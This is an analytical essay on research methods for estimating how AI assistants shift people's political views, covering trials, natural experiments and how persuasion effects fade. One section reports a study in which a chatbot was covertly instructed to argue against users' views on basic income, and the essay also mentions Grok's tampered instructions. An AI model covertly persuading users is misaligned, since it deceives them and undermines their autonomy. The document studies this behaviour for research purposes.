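In most trials, some people given AI don't use it, and some people in the control group start using it on their own. Suppose a researcher recruits 2,000 people who don't use an assistant and gives a random half of them a free subscription. A year later, 70% of that half and 20% of the control group use one. Suppose also that using an assistant shifts any person's views by 0.06 SD.

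| Type of person | Share of each group | Shift if given a subscription | Shift if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI only if given it | 50% | 0.06 | 0 |
| Uses AI either way | 20% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Uses AI in neither case | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.042 | 0.012 |

The difference between the averages, 0.030 SD, is the assignment effect. It measures how far views would move if a government or a company handed out subscriptions. Only people in the first row contribute to it, because the others behave the same way in both groups. Dividing 0.030 by the difference in use, 0.50, gives the complier effect of 0.06, which is the effect on people in the first row.

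The complier effect excludes people who would use AI whichever group they were assigned to. If AI moved their views by 0.20 SD instead of 0.06, both groups' averages would rise by the same amount and the estimate would still be 0.06. AI may influence these people the most, but this trial could not show whether it does.

The division also assumes that the offer does not put anyone off using AI, and that it changes views only by getting people to use AI. Suppose the subscription comes with a weekly email about current affairs that moves every recipient's views by 0.01 SD. The assignment effect rises to 0.04 and the complier effect to 0.08, so the division doubles the error from 0.01 to 0.02.

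Skipping these steps and comparing the people in the trial who used AI with those who didn't would bring selection back. If the 20% who would use AI anyway were also drifting left by 0.10 SD for other reasons, users in the subscription group would appear to have moved 0.089 SD further than the non-users, instead of 0.06.

AI use in the control group becomes a serious problem as a trial goes on. If 75% of the subscription group and 60% of the control group use an assistant after two years, the assignment effect falls to 0.009 SD, even though AI's effect on each user is unchanged. Dividing by 0.15, the difference in use between the groups, still gives 0.06 SD on average, but it multiplies the chance error by nearly seven, whereas dividing by 0.50 only doubled it. The researcher would need about eleven times as many participants to get the same precision as with a difference of 0.50.

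The estimate also becomes harder to interpret. Many people in the control group will have used AI for a few months and many in the other group for two years, so the trial partly compares short use with long use. And if both groups read AI summaries in search results, the trial can measure only the additional effect of using a chatbot.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez and colleagues altered the assistant. In the summer of 2026, they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and enrolled 4,423 of them on a chatbot platform they had built. The platform ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5, and offered web search, voice conversations and most of the other features people expect from a commercial assistant. Users could import their preferences from the assistant they already had.

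For four weeks, everyone got used to the platform by doing paid tasks such as planning a trip. On 4 August, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. They gave the assistant used by 1,422 people the hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on basic income, in a sentence or two and at most once per conversation. Another 1,106 people kept the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also kept it, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey. Everyone earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations.

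| | Covert arguments over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the side argued | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, treated as a vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the sentences naming basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
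| Increase in users' sense that the assistant was trying to persuade them | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero and could plausibly be as large as 0.069 SD. Drop-out is unlikely to explain the result, since 81% of each group answered the final survey.

Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect, with estimates between −0.020 and 0.023 SD. They are only weak evidence against the final result, because each included only one question about basic income and had only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 SD. They also show no sign that the effect grew over time, which is unsurprising for the early weeks, when few people had received the message.

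After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, identically for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention. Even with these changes, the assistant raised the subject in about 3.4% of their conversations.

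The rarity of persuasive arguments only partly explains the small effect. The complier effect, which adjusts for people who never heard an argument for the intended side, was 0.068 SD, still less than a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. Velez and colleagues used earlier conversations to predict who would give the assistant the most openings to argue. The top third heard an average of 1.87 persuasive arguments, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their views moved no further.

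Two other differences could explain the gap. A passing remark is a weaker argument than a conversation devoted to the subject. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, while someone in the covert group might have last heard about basic income a month earlier. The covert effect was 0.099 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, and 0.059 SD with a seven-day window. This suggests the effect fades, but people who talk about money the day before a survey may also differ from those who don't.

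The platform could change people's views. In the side test on social media, its favourable account moved views by 0.168 SD compared with a balanced one, but after nine weeks the effect had fallen to 0.03 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this test. The subject was certain to come up in it, and the initial effect was nearly five times the covert one, with similar software and many of the same people.

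Some users noticed the covert version. Its users rated the assistant as slightly more biased than users of the ordinary assistant did (by 0.12 SD), and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD each). But they trusted it just as much and sent about as many messages. Velez and colleagues argue that a company using a covert version would risk driving customers away. These small differences in stated intentions are only weak evidence of this, since nobody had yet left.

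### How far the result carries

Several design choices probably made persuasion easier than in ordinary life. Many Americans don't have firm opinions on basic income, and the subject connects naturally with jobs, prices and AI. Abortion, immigration and the war in Iran together came up in about 1% of conversations, compared with 4.5% for everyday money and work. The payments kept people talking to the assistant, and the changes to the digest and home page gave it more chances to bring up basic income. An assistant trying to shift views on abortion would have had far fewer chances, and its users would have been harder to persuade.

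Other choices probably made persuasion harder. The instruction was mild, and the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive or direct them to slanted sources. Participants had used the assistant for only about four weeks beforehand, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive information. A determined company could do more, and for longer, and the trial gives little idea of what longer exposure would do. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the effect was so small.

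The sample also had a larger share of Democrats (52%) and a smaller share of Republicans (16%) than registered voters in the three states (39% and 31%). The covert effect was larger among opponents of basic income, whom the assistant tried to persuade to support the policy (0.057 SD), than among supporters, whom it tried to turn against the policy (0.022 SD). One likely reason is that arguments for basic income were easier to slip into conversations. Opponents had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned basic income, and supporters had 1.8.

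More importantly, the trial tests the effect of a planted message on one issue. It can't measure the effect of ordinary use, because all three groups had that in common. The result suggests that one hidden instruction of this kind has little effect over eight weeks, but ordinary use could change people by more than 0.034 SD.

### Giving students a chatbot before an election

A trial in Benin comes closer to ordinary use. *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information* (Eke and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to recruit about 3,000 students at two public universities around the presidential election of 12 April 2026. A third receive nothing, a third are encouraged to use a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp, and the rest receive the same encouragement along with a second chatbot, AskVera, which checks facts. The researchers cover the cost, and students can ask whatever they like.

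The encouragement ran from 2 April to 15 May. The outcomes include political knowledge, turnout, candidate choice, policy positions and trust in institutions. The researchers also collect records of how the students used the chatbots. Because one group receives no chatbot, the researchers can estimate the effect of having one, which Velez and colleagues could not do in their trial.

Benin is a good place for this trial because only 32% of the population has internet access and mobile data is expensive. But university students are better connected than most people, and nothing stops the control group from using ChatGPT. The trial also relies on quizzes with rewards to get people to use the chatbots. If students follow the news more closely to win, the quizzes themselves could change their knowledge and opinions, even if the chatbots have no effect.

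With 1,000 people in each group and a correlation of 0.7 between views before and after, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an assignment effect of about 0.09 SD. If the encouragement raises chatbot use by 50 percentage points, using the chatbot would have to shift users' views by about 0.18 SD to produce an effect that large, which is more than the immediate effect in the social-media test. The trial could therefore find no effect on policy positions even if chatbot use had a modest one.

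Which candidate students vote for is likely to be the least informative outcome. Hairsine (2026), in *Benin's finance minister wins presidential election with 94%*, reports that the winner, Romuald Wadagni, faced a restricted field. When almost everyone votes for the same person, a chatbot can make little difference to how students vote, and some may not want to tell a researcher that they voted for anyone else. Students' knowledge, trust and policy positions can vary more.

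No results appear to have come out by early December 2026. The registration lists the trial as ongoing until June 2027.

### Trials in which everyone has a chatbot

In most long randomised trials of chatbots, every group uses one. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups. The groups differed in whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot and in what kind of conversation they had. The trial can show whether voice affects people differently from text, but not whether four weeks with a chatbot made people lonelier than four weeks without one. Fang and colleagues note that changes during the study could reflect holidays or the time of year.

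The participants also chose how much to use the chatbot, and heavier users tended to be lonelier at the end. Because the amount of use was not assigned at random, this comparison is as open to selection bias as one in a survey, and a randomised trial can contain many comparisons like it.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. It randomly assigned each person a chatbot that had access to their earlier conversations, one that had their answers to a long questionnaire, or one that had neither. In all three groups, people rated the chatbot as more competent and useful with each session and felt closer to it. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session, and neither kind of personalisation detectably changed that rate.

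Akbulut and colleagues attribute these increases to repeated exposure. They may be right, but the random assignment doesn't establish this, because all three groups had the same amount of exposure. The increases could also have come from the conversation topic, which changed from day to day, or from answering the same questions five times. Participants may also have worked out what the study was about. The analysis left out people who quit before the fifth day, so it describes only those who stayed.

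Some of these outcomes, such as ratings of the chatbot's competence, can only be measured in people who have used it. Others can be measured in people who haven't. By the end, participants rated seeking friendship from a chatbot 0.47 points more acceptable, and sharing intimate information with one 0.74 points more acceptable. The researchers could have asked the same questions of a group that spent 20 minutes a day writing about relationships on their own. If that group's rating for sharing intimate information had risen by 0.60 points, only 0.14 of the 0.74 points would have been due to the chatbot. Without such a group, we can't tell whether the chatbot caused all, some or none of the change.

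The differences between the three groups are stronger evidence. After the five days, people with either personalised chatbot were less likely than the third group to say that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable. Because the groups differed only by chance and in their chatbots, personalisation is the likely cause. However, this was one of many outcomes, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests.

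### Years of use and whole societies

Random assignment becomes harder to maintain as a trial gets longer. At the $40 a week that Zhao and colleagues paid, keeping people off AI for five years would cost $10,400 each, or $10.4 million for 1,000 people, not counting the cost of surveys. People who need an assistant for work would refuse to take part or would cheat. A trial that gives people access would be cheaper, but much of its control group would start using AI within a few years.

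Short trials cannot estimate long-term effects without an assumption about how the effect changes after the trial ends. If every eight weeks of covert arguments added another 0.034 SD, the total after a year would be about 0.22 SD. If the effect levelled off after the first eight weeks, it would stay at 0.034 SD. The eight-week trial's result is consistent with both. Longer trials have a different problem, because the products change while the trial runs. A five-year trial would estimate the effect of a series of assistants that nobody uses any more.

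A trial also misses influence that reaches both groups. In Benin, students with the chatbot share classes and friends with students who don't have it. If the chatbot moves its users by 0.09 SD and a third of that reaches the control group through conversation, the measured difference will be only 0.06 SD. Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning whole campuses or towns, but people in the same place tend to think alike, so each additional person adds less information. If 5% of the variation in views lies between campuses, 40 campuses with 100 students each provide about as much information as 670 students assigned one by one.

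Even then, a change in national newspapers, party programmes or laws would reach every campus at once. To measure that kind of influence in a randomised experiment, researchers would have to choose at random which countries get AI.

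## Using outages, bans and product changes as comparisons

Researchers can't randomly assign AI access to countries, but bans, outages and product changes sometimes create a similar comparison, called a natural experiment. Access to AI, or the content of its answers, changes on a known date for some people and not for others, and the cause is unrelated to how their views were about to change. For example, Italians lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023 while the French kept it, and the reason had nothing to do with anyone's political views.

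The researcher compares the changes in the two groups, as in a panel study, and still has to assume parallel trends. That assumption is easier to believe here because users in Milan, for example, didn't choose when they lost ChatGPT, so changes in their own lives didn't determine the timing.

| Event | Who is compared | What the researcher must assume | How long the groups stay apart |
|---|---|---|---|
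| National ban | People in that country and its neighbours | Nothing else moved opinion there, and the ban stopped people using AI | Four weeks in Italy |
| Outage | People who needed AI during the outage and people who needed it at other times | Outages don't coincide with political events, and people don't switch assistants | Minutes or hours |
| Staggered release | Countries with early and late access | Their views would have moved in parallel | Usually weeks or months |
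| Sudden change in slant | Users of that assistant and users of others | Users don't join or leave because of the change | Hours for Grok in May 2025, months for some new versions |
| Employer or university licence | Institutions that bought early and late | The timing is unrelated to trends in opinion, and the licence changes what people use | Possibly years |

### Bans and outages

The Italian government banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over data privacy, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy until 28 April. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares programmers in Italy with those in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban.

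Many Italians got round the ban. VPNs can make a computer appear to be in another country, and *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) estimates that the ban raised the share of Google searches about them by 20.6 percentage points over the first working week. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found a sizeable but brief fall in output after the ban, and attributes the recovery to users regaining access.

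These studies are about work, and researchers could have learned little about political views from the ban even if nobody had evaded it. If ChatGPT moved every Italian's views steadily by 0.03 SD over two years, a four-week break would change them by about 0.001 SD. With answers as stable as in the earlier panel example, a researcher would need roughly seven million people in each country to detect this change. Even with that sample, an Italian political scandal in the same month could shift national opinion and be mistaken for an effect of the ban.

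Outages are even shorter. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) measures how many seconds of ChatGPT downtime fell between a student's first and last attempts at a question. It uses that downtime to predict how closely the student's answer resembled ChatGPT's, and relates the predicted resemblance to grades. It also adjusts for the time each student took, because slower students run into more outages.

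Outages are suited to measuring effects on grades, which follow within minutes. A voter who can't reach an assistant can try again later or ask a different one. Even 20 hours of lost access in a year is only 0.2% of the year. An outage on the eve of an election might affect votes on an obscure ballot measure, but researchers would learn almost nothing from it about long-term views.

### Early and late releases

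Change.org, a petition website, gave people in the US, Great Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before giving it to people in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used this delay to estimate the tool's effects. The tool made the median petition 54 words (49%) longer and made petitions more alike, but didn't help them attract signatures or comments. The countries' petitions had followed similar trends before the release. People who wrote petitions both with and without the tool showed the same pattern.

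The same comparison would be less convincing for political views. Australia held a referendum on Indigenous representation on 14 October 2023, less than two weeks into the gap, which could have changed Australian opinion independently of AI. The other countries also had only an eleven-week head start. If AI moves views by 0.03 SD every year, that head start would produce a difference of about 0.006 SD between Australia and the other countries. The difference would disappear if the effect levels off.

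Companies also release features to different kinds of users at different times. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Households that already used ChatGPT anonymously gained the feature on a date they couldn't choose, although anyone who wanted it sooner could have opened an account. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) examines whether these households then used ordinary search engines less. A researcher with survey data could examine whether their views changed too.

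### ChatGPT's release and political arguments on Reddit

The Reddit study by Wang and colleagues reported more ideological divergence and less hostility after ChatGPT's release. It used the previous winter as its comparison and had no group without access to ChatGPT, so the effects of anything else that differed between the two winters can be mistaken for effects of ChatGPT.

The ideological divergence is probably regression to the mean. The group averages given earlier suggest this, and one of the study's own checks adds support. When Wang and colleagues moved the release date back a year, the main result reversed at nearly the same size, with liberals appearing to move right by 0.0033 and conservatives left by 0.0030. Liberal authors' comments were most liberal in autumn 2021, the months Wang and colleagues had used to classify them as liberal. They were 0.0049 more liberal then than in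 autumn 2020, and 0.0043 more liberal than in autumn 2022.

The fall in hostility is more credible but small, at about 0.004 points, or 0.03 standard deviations across comments. Toxicity, a separate measure of rude or abusive language, fell by about 0.002 points, or less than 0.01 standard deviations. Wang and colleagues equate this with moving a typical comment into the least toxic fifth, which such a small drop can do only because so many comments score close to zero.

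The end of the midterm campaign could explain even this small change. Wang and colleagues tested false release dates only for ideology, not for hostility. Comparing that winter with the winters after the 2014 and 2018 midterms would help test this explanation.

Hostility fell about three times as much among the most active authors as among the rest, even though the rest showed stronger signs of AI writing. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-written comments changed the tone of the forum and that other people followed. But the end of a campaign might also calm the most active authors more than the rest.

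To support their explanation, Wang and colleagues report that hostility also fell in comments they classified as human-written. But their 2019 detector could not reliably identify these comments. It gave the median comment only a 16.5% probability of being human, even though about three-quarters of the study period came before ChatGPT existed. The researchers treated the 30% of comments with the lowest scores as AI-assisted. One comment they give as an example openly quoted ChatGPT but scored 13%, probably high enough to count as human.

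The study provides even less evidence about people's views. Wang and colleagues caution that text can't show whether beliefs changed. Their ideology score partly reflects the topic, since "gas prices" counts as conservative language and "nursing homes" as liberal. A liberal who blames oil companies for high gas prices could therefore look more conservative. The researchers also compared the score with seven other automated measures of political leaning, and their published figures imply correlations of no more than about 0.03.

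### Words that ChatGPT prefers

Studies of speech avoid some of these problems because people in an unscripted conversation can't paste in a chatbot's words. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 824,634 podcast episodes that their software had classified as spontaneous. To find the words ChatGPT uses more often than people do, they had OpenAI's models edit human-written texts and recorded which words became more common, of which "delve" stood out most.

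They then used a method called synthetic control to estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. They took words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids and picked the 100 whose use had most closely tracked that of "delve" over the six years before ChatGPT's release. They weighted these words so that their combined use in those years matched that of "delve" as closely as possible, then used the same weighted combination to predict the use of "delve" after the release. If the prediction were 10 of every 1,000 episodes and "delve" actually appeared in 14.4, its use would be 44% above the prediction.

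In science and technology podcasts, the actual figure 13 to 18 months after the release was 44%. To check whether chance could explain the gap, Yakura and colleagues repeated the calculation for each of the 100 neutral words, and none differed as much from its prediction. Across the words typical of ChatGPT, use began to accelerate around the real release date but not around 28 earlier dates.

The method assumes that people did not change their speech in anticipation of the release, that the match before the release was close and stable, and that ChatGPT did not affect the comparison words. The last assumption is the hardest to defend. If people say "delve" instead of "explore", "explore" becomes less common and makes a misleading comparison. Yakura and colleagues therefore excluded words with similar meanings, but they accept that ChatGPT could have influenced the others.

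They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random for each participant. After a three-minute distraction, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. This shows that a chatbot can directly change the words people choose, though only over a few minutes.

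Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a similar pattern in 17 science and technology podcasts. Words associated with AI became about 23% more common on average after 2022, while their synonyms barely changed. But they chose words that had already become more common in writing since ChatGPT's release, so a general change in which words are fashionable could explain the result, and they leave the cause open. Yakura and colleagues have stronger evidence because they chose words based on how models changed a text, whether or not people had started using those words more.

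Political views rarely offer as clear a marker of AI influence as "delve", a word that campaigns and recessions don't lead people to use. If support for higher taxes rises, the cause could be an assistant, a budget crisis or a popular politician making the same argument. Researchers also have fewer comparisons to choose from. Yakura and colleagues could choose from thousands of words with monthly records, while most surveys ask a few dozen political questions every year or two. A news event can also change opinion on one issue and not the others, so questions whose answers used to move with opinion on that issue may stop doing so.

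The best political equivalent might be an unusual argument or a specific factual error that an assistant often repeats but newspapers and politicians don't. A researcher could look for it when people explain their views in their own words. Someone who repeats it probably picked it up from the assistant, directly or through other people, but may already have held the view it supports.

A word can also stop being a marker of AI influence. In the last six months of the data, ending in April 2026, people on science and technology podcasts used "delve" 15% less than predicted. Some speakers may have avoided it because it had become known as an AI word, and GPT-5 also uses it less than human writers do. A researcher who relied on "delve" alone might conclude that AI's influence on speech had vanished, even though "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than predicted.

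### Changes in slant and access that last

Grok's claims about "white genocide" in May 2025 look like a good natural experiment because the change was sudden and users had no part in it. According to a company statement quoted by 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. A researcher could compare people who asked Grok an unrelated question that day with people who asked one the day before.

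But the episode lasted only a few hours, so even if the researcher surveyed the same people for years, she would be looking for the lasting effect of a single reply. In the side test by Velez and colleagues, the effect of a whole conversation had almost disappeared after nine weeks. Grok's replies on the social network X were also public, so people who had asked it nothing could read them, though SpaceDaily reports that Grok later began deleting them. A much larger audience then learned about both the claims and the tampering from news coverage. A week later, President Trump confronted South Africa's president with similar claims at the White House.

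Lasting changes in an assistant's answers are more useful. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok's answers on abortion changed between Grok 3, tested in February 2026, and Grok 4.3, tested in July. If the new answers last a year, a researcher can compare Grok's users with users of other assistants over that year. In the audit's 7,500 scripted conversations, the supposed users differed only in political identity, and Grok's answers varied with that identity. The researcher would therefore need to measure the change in answers separately for liberals and conservatives.

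Users may also switch assistants. If Grok becomes more conservative and attracts conservatives from ChatGPT, its average user will be more conservative even if nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can account for this by grouping people by the assistant they used before the change and keeping them in that group whatever they use later. It also helps to know when an assistant's instructions changed. The Decoder (2025) reports that Grok's instructions have been public since the May incident, but a new model can change the answers even if the instructions stay the same.

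Licences could create the longest-lasting differences in access between groups. If one university buys an assistant for all its students in 2027 and a similar one waits until 2030, researchers can follow students who had enrolled before either decision. They have to assume that budgets and contracts determined the timing, and that students' views at the two universities would have changed in the same way without the assistant. The second assumption is doubtful if richer universities buy first, so researchers would want many universities in each group. The same design works for employers, but researchers must keep people who change jobs in their original group.

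Most students will use AI whether or not their university buys a licence, which shrinks the measurable difference just as it does in a long trial. A licence may have a much larger effect on which assistant they use, so comparing universities that choose different products could show whether several years with one assistant lead to different views from several years with another. Bans, outages and brief faults are too short for this, and a staggered release would work only if the gap lasted for years. Researchers have to survey students before the licences begin, because they can't measure those earlier views afterwards.

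## Estimating how fast effects fade and whether they add up

If universities start buying assistants in 2027, researchers will have to wait until the 2030s to see the effect of several years of use. Most existing experiments measure the effect of a single conversation, often minutes after it ends. To estimate the effect of long-term use from these experiments, researchers have to know how quickly the effect of one conversation fades and whether the next conversation adds to what is left.

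### A model of repeated exposure

A simple model needs two numbers. The dose is the amount by which each month's new exposure shifts a person's views. Retention, here, is the share of last month's effect that remains this month. Then:

effect this month = (retention × last month's effect) + dose

Suppose a person talks to an assistant about taxes once a month, each conversation moves her views 0.10 SD to the left, and retention is 39%. After the first conversation, the effect is 0.10 SD. A month later 0.039 remains, and the second conversation raises the total to 0.139. The third raises it to 0.154 and the fourth to 0.160. The gains shrink because a larger effect loses more each month. Growth stops when the monthly loss equals the dose:

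level = (retention × level) + dose

level = dose ÷ (1 − retention)

In this example the level is 0.10 ÷ 0.61, or 0.164 SD, about 1.6 times the effect of a single conversation. She nearly reaches it after four months, and ten more years of monthly conversations would hardly move her further. The effect is 0.164 SD just after a conversation but 0.064 SD just before the next one, so the result of a survey depends on when she answers it. If she stops discussing taxes with the assistant, the effect falls below 0.01 SD about three months after the last conversation.

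Retention also gives the half-life:

half-life = time between measurements × log(0.5) ÷ log(retention)

If 39% of an effect remains after a month, its half-life is 0.74 months, or about three weeks. Both calculations assume that effects fade at a constant rate, and the model also assumes that every conversation has the same effect. Research from before AI gives reasons to doubt both assumptions.

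### Adverts, articles and repeated messages

Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, estimated how long television adverts affected voters in the 2000 US presidential election. They used a survey of about 12,000 people, interviewed on different days between 1 September and the election, to compare voters in areas where a burst of adverts had just aired with voters in areas where one had aired weeks earlier. The effect's half-life was about four days. In the 2006 races for governor and Congress, it was one or two days.

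They also simulated a campaign in which the average household saw two adverts a day from one candidate and one from the other. In a presidential race, one day of this advantage gained the first candidate about 0.5 percentage points of the vote. Six weeks gained 2.9 points, measured the day after the last advert, which is nearly six times as much. The simple model gives the same build-up if 85% of the effect survives each day, a half-life of just over four days. In the smaller races, one day gained 2.5 points and six weeks only 2.6, because about half of each day's effect had faded by the next day.

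But the four-day figure depends on the shape of the curve. For the presidential adverts, a curve that falls at a constant rate gave a half-life of 11 days, while one that drops steeply and then flattens gave two days. The flattening curves fitted slightly better. Hill and colleagues suggest that most people form an opinion from whatever they can recall when asked, so the effect disappears when they forget the message. They suggest that a few people weigh the message as they hear it and store a new opinion, which lasts longer.

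Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, found a similar flattening. He ran 18 experiments, most of them repeats of other researchers' work, and questioned participants again after about ten days. On average, 44% of the immediate effect remained. He had expected effects to last in the experiments that gave people new information, and there 58% remained. He had expected them to fade in the experiments that mostly drew attention to things people already knew or felt, and there 18% remained.

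In one of the experiments, which had a third measurement, people who had read a newspaper opinion piece retained 52% of the effect after 10 days and 50% after 30. If the effect had kept shrinking by the same proportion every 10 days, only 14% would have been left by day 30. Coppock's results also show that retention can vary widely with the sample. When he ran an experiment about free trade on two groups, 49% of the effect survived among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, but only 12% in a nationally representative sample.

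These studies measure fading better than accumulation. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) tested both, using articles and clips presented as coming from Fox News or MSNBC. People who watched an MSNBC clip wanted to break up an average of 0.49 more technology companies than people who watched a cooking clip, and a week later the difference was 0.23. Other effects disappeared, and some grew, though with wide margins of error.

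To test whether effects add up, Baum and colleagues gave some participants two articles about marijuana from the same outlet, a week apart, and others only the later one. The result was almost useless because the effect of two Fox articles could have been anything from about −5 to nearly 6 times the effect of one. They calculate that repeating the experiment with all nine of its groups would take 36,439 people, even if the second article had as much effect as the first. They conclude that experiments of a realistic size can't measure accumulation unless researchers make strong assumptions about it.

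*Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* reports a clearer result from a five-wave panel of 2,588 people. Participants received either one message about climate change or three, spaced two days or a week apart. A week after treatment, 32% of the effect of a single message remained, compared with 83% of the effect of three. But three messages did not persuade people more than one did. Under the simple model, three weekly messages with 32% retention should have had 1.4 times the effect of one. Repetition seems to have slowed the fading without enlarging the effect. That advantage was gone after eight weeks, when 6–8% of people remained persuaded in either case.

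Changes in feelings towards the other party may fade faster than changes in policy views. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) combined results from 77 treatments meant to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans. The average treatment reduced it by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect faded within two weeks.

### What remains after a conversation with AI

Early research suggested that conversations with AI might have unusually lasting effects. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people discuss conspiracy theories with a chatbot, followed them for two months and reported a durable fall in belief. Velez and colleagues reported an average fall of 0.45 SD across nine trials of such conversations. But conspiracy theories may be a favourable case, because a chatbot can give believers facts that are new to them, and Coppock found that the effects of new information last.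 Lin and colleagues (2025) showed that AI conversations can also shift voters' preferences between candidates. These shifts may not last as long, since voters will hear the other side's arguments many times before polling day.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much the effects of AI persuasion fade on ordinary political issues. UK adults talked for an average of nine minutes with an AI model that tried to persuade them. A month later, participants in one experiment retained 36% of the effect of their first conversation with GPT-4o and 42% of the effect of their second. The example about taxes uses the midpoint, 39%.

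*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. In three experiments on UK policy issues, AI models and human persuaders, including championship debaters, tried to change people's minds by text. In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again, five to ten months after their conversations (a median of ten months). The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points on a 100-point scale, so about 14% remained. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. In a fourth experiment, AI had persuaded people to give money to charity, but about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

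Some effects of AI fade much sooner. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), Democrats talked to a chatbot that played a typical Republican. Their warmth towards Republicans rose by 0.46 SD compared with that of people who had discussed cats and dogs. A week later, the difference was 0.05 SD and no longer statistically significant. Adding data from an earlier experiment raised the one-week estimate to 0.12 SD, so a small effect may have lasted.

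Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, tested a fact-checking chatbot on about 2,200 people in the US, India and Singapore. The chatbot slightly improved their ability to spot photographs with false captions, but the advantage disappeared within a week. Spotting false captions is a skill, which might fade differently from an opinion.

By contrast, *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found no detectable fading over 14 days. Its 400 participants became more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and the estimated effect was 0.187 points on the study's scale both immediately and two weeks later. But the margin of error for the change between those dates was about 0.09 points, so the effect could have fallen by nearly half.

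### Fast loss, slow loss or both

The two studies by Hackenburg and colleagues imply very different half-lives: about three weeks if 39% of the effect remains after one month, and about three and a half months if 14% remains after ten. The 1.9 points remaining at ten months have a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3, which corresponds to half-lives of two to five months, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the studies.

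Neither half-life fits both results. With a half-life of three weeks, the initial 12.9-point effect would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point after ten months. With a half-life of three and a half months, 82% of the effect would have remained after one month, more than twice what the 2025 study found.

An effect that fades quickly at first and then slowly would fit both. Suppose 56% of the effect disappears within the first month, and the other 44% fades by 11% a month. Then 39% remains after one month and 14% after ten. This is plausible because the half-lives in the next table are mostly longer when calculated from later follow-ups, as they would be if fading slows down.

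| Study | Treatment | Follow-up | Share left | Half-life at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | Chat with a bot playing a Republican | 1 week | 11% | 2 days |
| Coppock | Average of 18 experiments | 10 days | 44% | 8 days |
| Coppock | Newspaper opinion pieces | 10 days | 52% | 11 days |
| Coppock | Newspaper opinion pieces | 30 days | 50% | 30 days |
| Velez and colleagues | Chat favourable to social media | 3 weeks | 60% | 29 days |
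| Velez and colleagues | Chat favourable to social media | 9 weeks | 18% | 25 days |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Chat on a political issue | 1 month | 36–42% | 20–24 days |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Chat on a UK policy issue | 10 months | 14% | 107 days |

But most of the rows come from different studies with different subjects, and only comparisons within a study can separate how effects fade over time from those differences. The effect of the opinion pieces nearly stopped fading, while the effect of the social media conversations did not level off in this way. If the conversations' effect had kept fading as it did in the first three weeks, 22% would have been left after nine weeks, close to the 18% that Velez and colleagues found. Their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest lasting effect.

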